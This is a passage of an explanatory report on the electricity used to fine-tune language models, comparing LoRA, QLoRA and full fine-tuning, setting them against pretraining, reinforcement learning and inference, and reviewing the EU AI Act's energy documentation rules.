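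The choice of model affected energy use far more than the choice of method. One run of full fine-tuning on the legal BERT used about a fourteenth of the energy of a QLoRA run on Llama 3.1 8B. BERT scored 0.883 and Llama scored 0.891, which was not a statistically significant difference. For a narrow task like this one, a company could save more electricity by starting from a small model than by choosing an efficient way to train a large one.

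However, the comparison leaves out the energy used to search for good settings. For each BERT configuration, Koniaris and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings with five runs each. If those runs were as long as the final ones, the search used more than 3 kWh per configuration. The Llama model used standard settings and needed no search.

### Evidence from the 8-billion-parameter model

Koniaris and colleagues also measured the energy used by QLoRA on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the example model. Each run used 0.19 to 0.21 kWh. The training set contained about 3,700 sentences averaging 37 words, and each run went through it nine times, for a total of roughly 1.6 million tokens. At that rate, the Warsaw company's 100 million tokens would use about 12 kWh. The true figure is lower, perhaps by half, because the 1.6 million tokens exclude the instructions and answers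 that the models also processed.

Even 6 kWh is well above the conversion formulas' figure for a LoRA run on H100 chips, which is 2.2 kWh including the rest of the server. Two likely reasons are that short sentences leave a large chip underused and that 4-bit weights must be restored to higher precision for each calculation. The company's CVs are longer than single sentences, so its figure should fall between these estimates.

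Chebbi and Kolade (2025), in *Towards EnergyGPT*, used both full fine-tuning and LoRA to adapt Llama 3.1 8B to texts about the energy industry. They did not meter electricity, but it can be estimated from the run time. Full fine-tuning ran on four A100 chips for about six days, or 576 chip-hours. At the A100's maximum of 400 watts, that is about 230 kWh for the chips alone. The run covered 3,040 steps of 256 examples, each with up to 4,096 tokens. If most examples were close to that limit, the model processed about 3 billion tokens, and the chips used about 7 kWh per 100 million tokens. The earlier estimate for full fine-tuning on A100s was 4.2 kWh per 100 million tokens, assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

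The LoRA run took 4,400 steps to stop improving, 45 per cent more than full fine-tuning. Each LoRA step takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning step, so the whole run needed about 96 per cent as much computation. LoRA therefore saved almost no computation, although Chebbi and Kolade describe its training cost as significantly lower.

Experts rated answers to open questions from 0 to 10 for factual and technical quality, and gave the original model 3.83, the LoRA version 4.03 and the fully fine-tuned version 4.76. But on multiple-choice questions the LoRA version did slightly better than the fully fine-tuned one, with 89 per cent correct against 86. Chebbi and Kolade trained each version only once. They put adapters only beside attention matrices, which Thinking Machines found to work less well than covering all layers, so a better LoRA set-up might have needed fewer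 steps.

If LoRA saves a share s of the energy per token, it can process 1 / (1 − s) times as many tokens as full fine-tuning before it uses more energy in total. With a saving of a third, the limit is 1.5 times, and with the 40 per cent typical of Akhmetzhanov and Park's transformers, it is 1.67 times. The LoRA run on energy texts came close to the first limit. In the maths experiment by Biderman and colleagues, LoRA still scored slightly below full fine-tuning after four times as many passes over the data (eight against two), which is far beyond both limits.

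### Why memory and electricity diverge

LoRA saves memory for every parameter it leaves fixed, but every token still has to run through the whole model.

Akhmetzhanov and Park also tested BitFit, which trains little more than the constants that some layers add to their output. In TinyLlama, it trained 90,000 parameters, a fiftieth of the number that LoRA trained. But its energy use on the two transformers was always within 10 per cent of LoRA's, and its scores were usually much worse. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains only 384 parameters in a model of about a billion. Its overhead comes from memory use and data movement, because it keeps several parallel copies of the signal that passes between layers. Doubling the number of copies increased both time and energy use.

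Model size probably explains much of the conflict between the two 2026 comparisons. A chip takes a few microseconds to start any operation, however little arithmetic it involves. In BERT, a typical attention matrix is 768 numbers wide. Multiplying it by a batch of 16 sentences, or about 800 tokens, takes about 9 microseconds on a chip that completes 100 trillion FLOP per second. The two small multiplications that LoRA adds can take a similar time, although they involve far fewer FLOP. In the example model, multiplying an attention matrix by a 2,048-token text takes nearly 700 microseconds, so the delay from two extra operations is minor.

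By this reasoning, LoRA should save the Warsaw company electricity, as it did for Qwen3 and TinyLlama. However, Biderman and colleagues found LoRA slower than full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model when they used software they had not tuned for speed. Tuning the software may therefore matter as much as the size of the model.

Checkpointing saves memory but uses more energy. *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs* (2026) reports measurements on two small image-recognition models. Full checkpointing raised fine-tuning energy by 17 to 39 per cent on one model and 32 to 37 per cent on the other. Checkpointing only half the layers of the first model raised it by 9 to 30 per cent, depending on the fine-tuning method. On the second model, partial checkpointing sometimes used more energy than full checkpointing.

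### What a company can do with the memory it saves

Memory savings can reduce electricity use indirectly, by allowing larger batches, less checkpointing or fewer chips. Larger batches keep the chip busier, but LoRA leaves less memory for them than its small number of trained parameters suggests. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) found that LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model could still need up to 64 GB in some configurations, because activations took up most of the memory.

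Using fewer chips can save a lot of energy. In the metered LoRA runs that Newkirk and colleagues analysed, 64 servers used more than three times as much energy as one. A method that lets a company use one server instead of several could save electricity even if the amount of arithmetic stayed the same. The Warsaw company would save less by moving from four chips to one, because four chips in the same server lose only a few per cent of their time to communication.

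The company may lose the saving in arithmetic, depending on how it uses the memory. The table assumes one pass over the 100 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, with each chip processing one sequence at a time.

| Method and hardware | Memory per chip | Checkpointing | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on four 80 GB chips | about 66 GB | none | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| LoRA on one 80 GB chip | about 51 GB | none | 3.2 × 10^18 |
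| LoRA on one 24 GB card | about 21 GB | full | 4.8 × 10^18 |
| QLoRA on one 24 GB card | about 18 GB | selective | slightly over 3.2 × 10^18, plus restoring the weights |

LoRA on the 24 GB card needs as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning on four large chips, because the second forward pass adds as much arithmetic as LoRA saves. Renting the card would still cost less than renting the four chips, and the electricity used would depend on how efficient each chip is.

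QLoRA might even use less energy than LoRA on the small card, because it frees enough memory for selective checkpointing, which adds little time. It is uncertain whether this makes up for the overhead of restoring the weights. That overhead was measured at 16 to 76 per cent, which overlaps with the 17 to 39 per cent measured for full checkpointing, and both ranges come from much smaller models. The company could find out by running each method for a few minutes and reading the card's power sensor.

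On a rented 80 GB chip, LoRA with 16-bit weights is a better choice than QLoRA for saving electricity. QLoRA makes sense when the 16-bit weights don't fit in memory, or when they fit only with so much checkpointing that training slows down. Training fewer layers should save more electricity than either method, but GreenTrainer's results show that the loss of quality can be severe. Full fine-tuning could use the least electricity if LoRA needed several times as many passes over the data to reach the same result.

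### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

When comparing the energy use of fine-tuning methods, the most important thing to hold fixed is the quality of the finished model. An experimenter would choose a target score, train with each method until the model reached it, and compare the energy used. Comparing methods after an equal number of training passes favours those that use less energy per pass but learn more slowly.

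The target should be a score on the task itself, because models with the same training loss can differ in how well they perform it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, trained code-writing models with seven methods, stopping each run when the loss settled at around 1.0. Prompt tuning of their 16-billion-parameter model produced working code without detected security flaws in 80.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 74.5 per cent for LoRA.

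Lee and colleagues also varied the settings with model size, using LoRA at rank 16 for the 1-billion-parameter model, rank 8 for models of 6 to 7 billion, and rank 4 for the largest. They similarly shortened the trained prompts for larger models. These choices are reasonable for getting good results from each model, but any difference in energy between a small and a large model would reflect both size and settings. The experiment didn't include full fine-tuning, so it provides no baseline for measuring how much energy any of the seven methods saved.

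Energy comparisons also need to use the same hardware. By the conversion formulas, an H100 uses about 45 per cent less electricity than an A100 for the same job at the same utilisation. LoRA typically saved about the same percentage on the transformers that Akhmetzhanov and Park tested.

Experimenters also need to measure power instead of assuming it. Avinash could not read the sensor on an RTX 4060, so multiplied each running time by an assumed 95 watts. The estimates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model were 0.19 joules per token with an ordinary optimiser, 0.15 with a paged one, and 0.26 with the paged optimiser and bfloat16 instead of fp16, an older 16-bit number format. Since Avinash used the same wattage for every run, the estimates reflect only differences in speed. On Akhmetzhanov and Park's card, average power during training ranged from 187 to 435 watts.

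Avinash's conclusion that bfloat16 wastes energy on such cards also rests on one run in each format. The runs had different limits on text length, 2,048 and 1,024 tokens, but this probably mattered little because the texts averaged only about 164 tokens. The drop in speed from 628 to 360 tokens per second is large enough to justify repeating the test with metered power. Until someone does, a developer with a similar card has reason to try both formats before a long run.

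A fair comparison would also cover the whole computer. Akhmetzhanov and Park's power figures never exceed the card's 450-watt rating and apparently cover only the card. For TinyLlama on LaMP-1, full fine-tuning took 40.9 minutes, QLoRA 39.8 and LoRA 23.4. If the rest of the computer drew a constant 100 watts, the comparison would change as follows.

| Method | Card alone | With 100 watts for the rest |
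|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 257 Wh | 325 Wh |
| QLoRA | 188 Wh | 254 Wh |
| LoRA | 144 Wh | 183 Wh |

QLoRA's energy saving over full fine-tuning falls from 27 per cent for the card alone to 22 per cent for total electricity use, because QLoRA took almost as long to run. LoRA's saving stays at 44 per cent because it shortened the run by nearly the same proportion as it cut the card's energy. Measuring only the card therefore overstates the percentage saving from a method that lowers the card's power without shortening the run.

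Finally, comparisons should use the best settings for each method and include the energy spent finding them, since a few full-length trial runs can use as much energy as LoRA saves.

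## How fine-tuning compares with pretraining and everyday use

Full fine-tuning on the Warsaw company's data uses about 3.9 kWh by the earlier estimate, and pretraining the same model took roughly 440,000 times as much. That ratio applies to a single successful run by a small company. Experiments and repeated runs raise the total, and the leading laboratories now do further training on a scale that can exceed pretraining.

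### Two disclosed pretraining runs

Meta used 1.46 million chip-hours to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B. That comes to about 1,700 megawatt-hours at the chips' rated power, with the same server overhead and PUE as in the company's fine-tuning estimate. Meta's pretraining data was 150,000 times as large as the company's fine-tuning data, and the rest of the gap in energy use comes from Meta's lower chip utilisation.

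Published energy figures for fine-tuning are sparse but consistently far below those for full training, according to the review *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The most detailed figures are in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured chip power during the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They multiplied the chips' energy by 1.74 to cover the other computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.2. The results below are for the smaller model, up to and including its fine-tuning on example answers.

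| Stage | Tokens | Chip-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 trillion | 234,475 | 303,950 kWh |
| Further training on selected and long texts | 150 billion | 9,629 | 8,522 kWh |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 22.7 billion | 2,409 | 2,894 kWh |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 1.7 billion | 167 | 196 kWh |

Fine-tuning on instructions took about 1/1,550 of the electricity of pretraining. At the fine-tuning rate per token, the Warsaw company's 100 million tokens would use 11.5 kWh, three times the earlier estimate of 3.9 kWh. Pretraining used 5.1 kWh per 100 million tokens. Under the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the chips reached about 30 per cent utilisation in pretraining and 12 per cent in fine-tuning on instructions. Part of this difference would disappear if the developers trained on the instructions more than once. But engineers also have little reason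 to spend weeks making a run of 167 chip-hours efficient, and the same would be true at the company. The 3.9 kWh estimate is therefore optimistic, though even 11.5 kWh is only about 1/150,000 of what pretraining took.

### Failed runs, other companies and repeated updates

Development, which includes failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of different data, used 82 per cent of the 8.34 million chip-hours that went into Olmo 3. The share was 68.5 per cent for pretraining and 92.9 per cent for fine-tuning on examples, so fine-tuning took 13 chip-hours of development for every chip-hour in a final run.

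At that ratio, the Warsaw company's total would rise from 3.9 to 55 kWh and its rent from $10 to about $140. But the company would probably need far fewer experiments, because it can start from published settings, while the Olmo 3 developers were working out a new method.

Development's share of the total impact seems to have grown as training acquired more stages. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) estimated that developing an earlier series of models had about half the impact of training them, or a third of the total. Morrison, Smith and Strubell describe the same share as half of the total, but 82 per cent is well above either figure.

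Company accounts also support this. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The remainder covers failed attempts, but also basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do.

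The total also depends on how many organisations fine-tune the same model. If one in a hundred of Llama 3.1 8B's 1.57 million monthly downloads led to a run like the Warsaw company's, the runs would together use 61 megawatt-hours a month and exceed the energy used for pretraining after a little over two years. The real proportion is unknown, since many downloads are automatic or come from people who only want to use the model.

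The energy used by updates adds up more slowly for a small company. Retraining on the full dataset every month would use 47 kWh a year. Some developers update their models far more often. Cursor's *Composer*, the product page for a coding model, describes a system that learns from users' interactions and releases an improved version several times a day.

### Further training at the leading laboratories

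*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training. This stage used to take comparatively little compute. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 had probably taken less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. But it also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year.

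SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the improvements came from post-training alone.

*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk by Lambert (2026), gives the most recent estimates, which also come from SemiAnalysis and cover Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67 per cent of the two companies' compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5 to 55 per cent. The remaining 38 per cent in late 2026 went to other uses, including answering users' queries. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm and can only estimate these shares, so the exact numbers deserve caution, but the shift is large enough that even a considerable error would not erase it.

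Lambert gives several reasons why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. One is that the tasks have become longer. In a day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering problem lasted 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and one turn for mathematics and science. Another is that laboratories run other language models to grade answers that no simple program can check.

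Olmo 3 provides measurements of this stage on a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of all its chip-hours, including those spent on development, and post-training as a whole took 21 per cent. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, post-training after the shared fine-tuning used 98,464 kWh, 17 times as much as for the version that answers without long reasoning. At 7 billion parameters the ratio was less than two, so the factor of 17 is not a general rule.

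Most of that electricity went into generating answers, which took 87 per cent of the 98,464 kWh for the larger reasoning model. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for new answers. For the two 7-billion-parameter versions, reinforcement learning used 96 and 633 kWh per 100 million tokens of training text, compared with about 12 kWh for fine-tuning on ready-made examples. If the Warsaw company chose reinforcement learning, its 3.9 kWh figure would no longer be a useful guide to its electricity use.

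Further training can also take more compute than training the original model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute went into its own additional training. By that figure, the additional training took nearly six times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5.

Theoretical work has not established how far the shift will go. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from experiments with small models and concludes that reinforcement learning should take a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, while pretraining always gets the largest share. SemiAnalysis's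 estimates contradict the result about pretraining, at least for the two companies they cover.

### Electricity per query

Using a trained model is called inference. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) was one of the first papers to compare training, fine-tuning and inference for the same models. It used BLOOMz, an existing family of models fine-tuned from the earlier BLOOM models.

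| | BLOOMz-7B | BLOOMz-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 51,686 kWh | 10,505 kWh |
| Fine-tuning | 7,571 kWh | 543 kWh |
| One query | 0.1 Wh | 0.054 Wh |
| Queries that use as much as all the training | 593 million | 205 million |

Fine-tuning the larger model took 15 per cent as much electricity as pretraining it, a far higher proportion than for Olmo 3's instruction tuning. It used about as much electricity as 76 million queries. Luccioni and colleagues calculated the electricity used for fine-tuning from the chips' rated power, so the true figure was probably lower. The queries were also very short, with average inputs ranging from 28 to 134 tokens and average answers of at most 14 tokens.

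With 10 million users a day, each sending one query, BLOOMz-7B would have used as much electricity answering them in two months as in all its training. Large companies were already using more energy to run models than to train them before chatbots became popular. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (2024) cites Google's figures for 2019 to 2021, when inference (running trained models) took 60 per cent of the energy for machine learning and training took 40 per cent. Meta divided its AI power capacity into 70 per cent for inference, 20 per cent for training and 10 per cent for experiments.

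Energy per query has since changed in both directions. Google reported a 33-fold reduction within one year for the median text prompt to its Gemini apps, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). Reasoning models, however, use more energy because they write much longer answers. Zschache and Hartwig's tests show the size of this effect. They used H100 chips to run several models, which sorted 189 letters from the public about a German nuclear waste site into 14 categories. The energy figures below are averages per letter.

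| Model | Energy per letter | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier using ready-made text representations | 0.0006 Wh | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 Wh | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.257 Wh | 48% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B | 0.42 Wh | 37% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B | 3.7 Wh | 46% |

Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 14 and hardly affected accuracy on this task. The two ordinary Llama models differed in energy use by about as much as they differed in size. Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, similarly found that energy per request rose almost in proportion to model size, in tests of models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

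At 0.031 Wh per letter, about 126,000 letters would take as much electricity as the Warsaw company uses to fine-tune the example model. CVs are longer, so fewer of them would use the same amount.

### When a smaller model pays back its fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can save electricity overall if it lets a small model do the work of a large one. The company first spends energy on the fine-tuning run and then saves a little with every query. The break-even point is

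number of queries = fine-tuning energy ÷ (energy per query of the large model − energy per query of the small model)

Based on the figures for the two ordinary Llama models, each letter saves 0.226 Wh. Dividing the company's 3,900 Wh by 0.226 Wh gives about 17,000 letters. The next table shows how much this result depends on the inputs.

| Fine-tuning energy | Large model replaced | Letters to break even |
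|---|---|---|
| 3.9 kWh, the earlier estimate | Llama 3.1 70B | 17,000 |
| 11.5 kWh, at the rate for Olmo 3's instructions | Llama 3.1 70B | 51,000 |
| 55 kWh, with as many experiments as for Olmo 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | 243,000 |
| 3.9 kWh | Reasoning version of Llama 70B | 1,060 |

The energy per letter leaves out the data centre's cooling and power losses, while the fine-tuning energy includes them. Using a PUE of 1.2 for both lowers the break-even point from 17,000 letters to about 14,000. A company that processes 1,000 letters a day would reach that point in two weeks. If it retrains the model every month, it has to break even again each time.

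The formula assumes that the fine-tuned small model does the job as well as the large one. Zschache and Hartwig did not fine-tune any of their language models, so their tests do not show whether Llama 3.1 8B could make up the 13 percentage points. The tests do show that the company should also try something simpler, because the classifier gave the best result after training on only 189 examples and used about a fiftieth of the energy of the 8-billion-parameter model. This does not hold for every task. In predicting the number of stars from the text of a review, Llama 3.1 70B was right 67 per cent of the time and the classifier 43 per cent.

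Idle chips are a bigger problem for a small company. Pronk and Zhao found that energy per request fell as more requests arrived at once, levelling off at about 100 simultaneous requests. A cloud service that runs a large model for thousands of customers can keep its chips busy this way, but the company's own model might be idle most of the day. At 1,000 texts a day, the smaller model saves 0.23 kWh, but a chip that draws an assumed 100 watts while idle uses up to 2.4 kWh a day. The company would then never recover the electricity used for fine-tuning, however little that was. It could avoid this by processing its CVs in one batch each night and switching the chip off afterwards, or by renting capacity on a shared server.

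### Whether cheaper training leads to more training

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists call the general phenomenon the rebound effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, applies it to AI, drawing on work by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford. The rebound is direct when people use a system more because it has become more efficient, and indirect when they spend the time or money saved on something else that consumes resources. On this view, AI companies systematically reinvest their efficiency gains in larger markets and new demand.

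*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) states that a direct rebound occurs only if efficiency improves and demand rises in response. If LoRA saves a third of the energy per run, a 50 per cent rise in the number of runs cancels the saving. The paper predicts that even if hardware became ten times more efficient and software a thousand times more efficient, developers would use up the gains on deeper reasoning and wider deployment.

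The main evidence is historical. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) points out that the use of computing has expanded as chips and data centres have become more efficient and computing has become cheaper. But this does not show how much of the growth came from efficiency, because AI models also became far more useful over the same period, and demand would have risen even if the price of each computation had stayed the same. Economists disagree about the strongest form of the effect, in which total consumption ends up higher than before. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) notes that some authors reject it, but that theoretical work and several broad studies make it at least a reasonable hypothesis.

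For the Warsaw company, any rebound from lower prices should be weak, because LoRA would save it only about $3 in rent on a project that costs $4,000 in staff time. Lower memory requirements are more likely to cause a rebound, because QLoRA makes fine-tuning possible on a gaming card and so allows runs that would not otherwise have happened. The leading laboratories, by contrast, can put almost any compute they save into more reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis's figures are consistent with that, but they could equally reflect how well reinforcement learning works.

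Direct evidence for fine-tuning would require a count of runs, and their energy use, before and after methods such as LoRA became common. It would also have to cover how people use the models. No such count seems to exist. An extra run whose model replaces a 70-billion-parameter one can save as much energy as the run used after about 17,000 short texts, while a run that makes a new product possible adds the electricity for both training and use.

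## What the AI Act says about energy and the environment

The AI Act requires providers of some general-purpose models to record each model's energy consumption and show the record to authorities on request. Its other provisions on energy give tasks to the European Commission or encourage voluntary measures. The Act sets no limit on the energy used to train or run a model, and no minimum efficiency. It will not produce a count of fine-tuning runs or a total for the electricity they use.

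| Provision | Whom it concerns | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | Record training computation and energy consumption | Binding, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Article 11, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Record computational resources | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 40(2) | Commission | Request standards on energy and resource use | Binding |
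| Article 112(6) and (7) | Commission | Review energy standards and voluntary codes by 2 August 2028 | Binding |
| Article 53(5) and (6) | Commission | Fix measurement methods; change what providers must record | Optional power |
| Article 95(2)(b) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Codes of conduct on environmental sustainability | Voluntary |
| Annex XIII(c) | Commission | Use training energy as a clue to a model's scale | One criterion among several |
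| Article 1(1) | – | Names environmental protection among the Act's aims | No duty of its own |

### The energy entry in a model's documentation

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Point 2(d) covers the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

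A provider that does not know a model's energy consumption may estimate it from information about computational resources. The result depends heavily on which information the provider uses. Meta used 1.46 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, which gives about 1,020 megawatt-hours at the chips' rated power. If Meta started from the computation alone, 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and assumed 40 per cent utilisation, it would get 500,000 chip-hours and 350 megawatt-hours. The annex seems to allow both calculations, although the lower one relies on a utilisation far above the roughly 14 per cent that Meta's chips achieved. The annex doesn't specify whether to include the rest of the server and the cooling, which would raise the higher figure to about 1,700 megawatt-hours.

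The wording leaves unclear which activities are covered. Point 2 introduces its list as information about "the process for the development", which suggests that only training is covered. But point 2(d) refers expressly to resources for training, while point 2(e) refers to the model's energy consumption without limiting it to training. In *AI, Climate, and Transparency*, Alder, Ebert and colleagues (2024) criticise the Act for leaving out the energy that models consume in use, and propose an interpretation that would include it. Use could account for most of a popular model's total energy consumption.

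Failed runs and experiments took 82 per cent of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, so a provider that reported only the final runs would leave out most of the computation. The phrase about the development process arguably covers experiments too, but the annex does not mention them.

Providers must supply the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the developer of a small model can probably give less detail. Section 2 of the annex adds requirements for models with systemic risk, covering evaluation, adversarial testing and system architecture. None of these concerns energy, so providers of very large models face the same two entries as providers of small ones.

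A provider that keeps no documentation risks a fine. A provider that documents enormous energy consumption has complied.

Companies that build on a model have no right to see its energy figure. Article 53 entitles them to the information listed in Annex XII, such as the model's capabilities, limitations and technical requirements. The summary that every provider must publish describes only the training content. The Warsaw company knows how many chip-hours Llama 3.1 8B took to train because Meta chose to publish the number.

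The duty does not apply to everyone who uses or changes a model. White & Case point out that it falls on providers, not deployers, so an employer that uses the CV-ranking tool does not have to record anything. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who fine-tune a model become its providers only in exceptional cases.

### The exemption for open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts many open models from the documentation duty, including the entries on computation and energy. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and an exempt provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content.

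Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider that publishes a model's weights qualifies for the exemption only if the licence meets certain conditions and the provider does not monetise the model. A licence does not qualify if it restricts use by companies with more than a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, so the example model apparently falls outside the exemption. Meta would then need to have its documentation ready by August 2027, the deadline for older models.

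The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, justify lighter treatment of open models on the ground that open release already makes a model transparent. This holds for much of Annex XI, since anyone with the files can count the parameters and examine the architecture. Energy consumption, however, cannot be worked out from the finished weights, which contain no record of the chips used in training, their utilisation or the data centre's cooling. An outsider who knows the number of training tokens can estimate the FLOP, but under the AI Office's template for the public summary, providers report the size of the training data only in broad ranges.

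Some developers of open models, such as Olmo 3, publish far more than the Act would require, but the exemption makes this disclosure voluntary.

### High-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems prepare a different set of documents, which *Annex IV* describes. The annex lists the computational resources used to "develop, train, test and validate the AI system" but has no entry for energy.

The Warsaw company could report 3.3 H100 chip-hours for the final run of its CV-ranking tool, plus the chip-hours used for trial runs and tests. An authority could use the chip-hours to estimate electricity use, but the company would not have to calculate or measure it. If the company is small or medium-sized, it may use a simplified form that the Commission has to design.

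The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including any incident or malfunction that leads to serious harm to the environment. A control system that caused a chemical spill would clearly qualify. The reporting duty would not cover a system that uses a lot of electricity while working as intended, because it has not malfunctioned.

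Two further provisions allow some uses of AI on environmental grounds. Article 46 lets authorities authorise a high-risk system for exceptional reasons, including environmental protection, before it has completed the usual conformity checks. Article 59 lets developers in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised test programme, reuse personal data for certain public purposes, including work on pollution, climate change and energy sustainability.

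### What the Commission must do, and what it may do

Under Article 40, the Commission must ask the European standards bodies for documents on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and on reporting and documentation to improve the resource performance of AI systems, for example by reducing a high-risk system's consumption of energy and other resources over its lifecycle.

Such standards would have limited legal effect. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard for measuring a model's electricity use could provide this presumption, because providers must document energy consumption. The Act does not require efficient training, so a company could ignore a standard for it without breaking the Act.

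A potentially more important provision, Article 53(5), lets the Commission specify how providers measure and calculate computation and energy, so that their documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". It would do so through a delegated act, a legal instrument in which the Commission fills in the details of a law. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, and either could extend this by another three. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

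With a method of this kind, the Commission could settle several of the ambiguities in Annex XI, for example by requiring providers to include cooling or to use metered electricity where they have it. Article 53(6) also lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments, so it could presumably add an entry for energy per query or for water. It probably could not introduce an efficiency limit this way, because delegated acts may change only the non-essential parts of a law. Even an energy label seems to go beyond the Commission's existing powers. MLex reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, that the Commission was exploring one but lacked a legal basis for it in the AI Act.

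By 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a report on progress with standards for energy-efficient model development. The report must assess whether further measures are necessary, "including binding measures or actions". By the same date, the Commission must also evaluate the voluntary codes of conduct, including what they achieve for environmental sustainability.

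A report does not commit the Commission to propose anything. If the Commission did propose a limit, Parliament and the Council would have to agree, which took more than three years for the original Act. They adopted the Digital Omnibus in under eight months, but that was a narrower amendment, and deadlines were approaching. Binding efficiency rules therefore look unlikely before 2030 unless the Commission acts ahead of its review.

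### Voluntary codes of conduct

Article 95 requires the AI Office and the member states to facilitate codes of conduct for AI systems of every risk level. One of the subjects it lists is how to assess and reduce a system's environmental impact, including through energy-efficient programming and efficient ways to design, train and use AI. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators to measure whether companies achieve them.

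These codes of conduct add commitments that the law does not impose. They are separate from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can use to show that they meet binding duties. Individual companies or their associations can write a code of conduct, and civil society organisations and researchers can take part.

The Warsaw company could adopt such a code on its own. It might promise to publish the kilowatt-hours for every fine-tuning run and to test a small model before training a larger one, though the AI Act has no penalty for breaking either promise. Testing a small model first would probably save more energy than a general commitment to LoRA, judging by the comparison of BERT and Llama on EU laws.

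### Energy as a clue to a model's scale

Training energy also appears in the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether a model has systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model even if its training took less than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), also include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, test results and the number of users.

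Another criterion is the amount of computation used for training. The Commission can measure it in FLOP or infer it from a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, training time and energy consumption. The assessment treats high energy use as evidence that a model is large and capable, and does not consider the environmental effect.

Energy use gives only a rough estimate of computation. At 40 per cent utilisation and the chips' rated power, 10^25 FLOP would take about 8,900 megawatt-hours on A100s, 4,900 on H100s and 3,100 on B200s. Utilisation as low as Meta's 14 per cent could raise the H100 figure to nearly 14,000. To estimate computation from energy, an investigator would need to know the type of chip and roughly how efficiently the developer used it, which is presumably why the annex refers to a combination of variables.

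### Environmental protection as an aim

Under Article 1, one purpose of the Act is to ensure a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The article imposes no duty on companies, but courts use a law's stated purpose when they interpret its other provisions.

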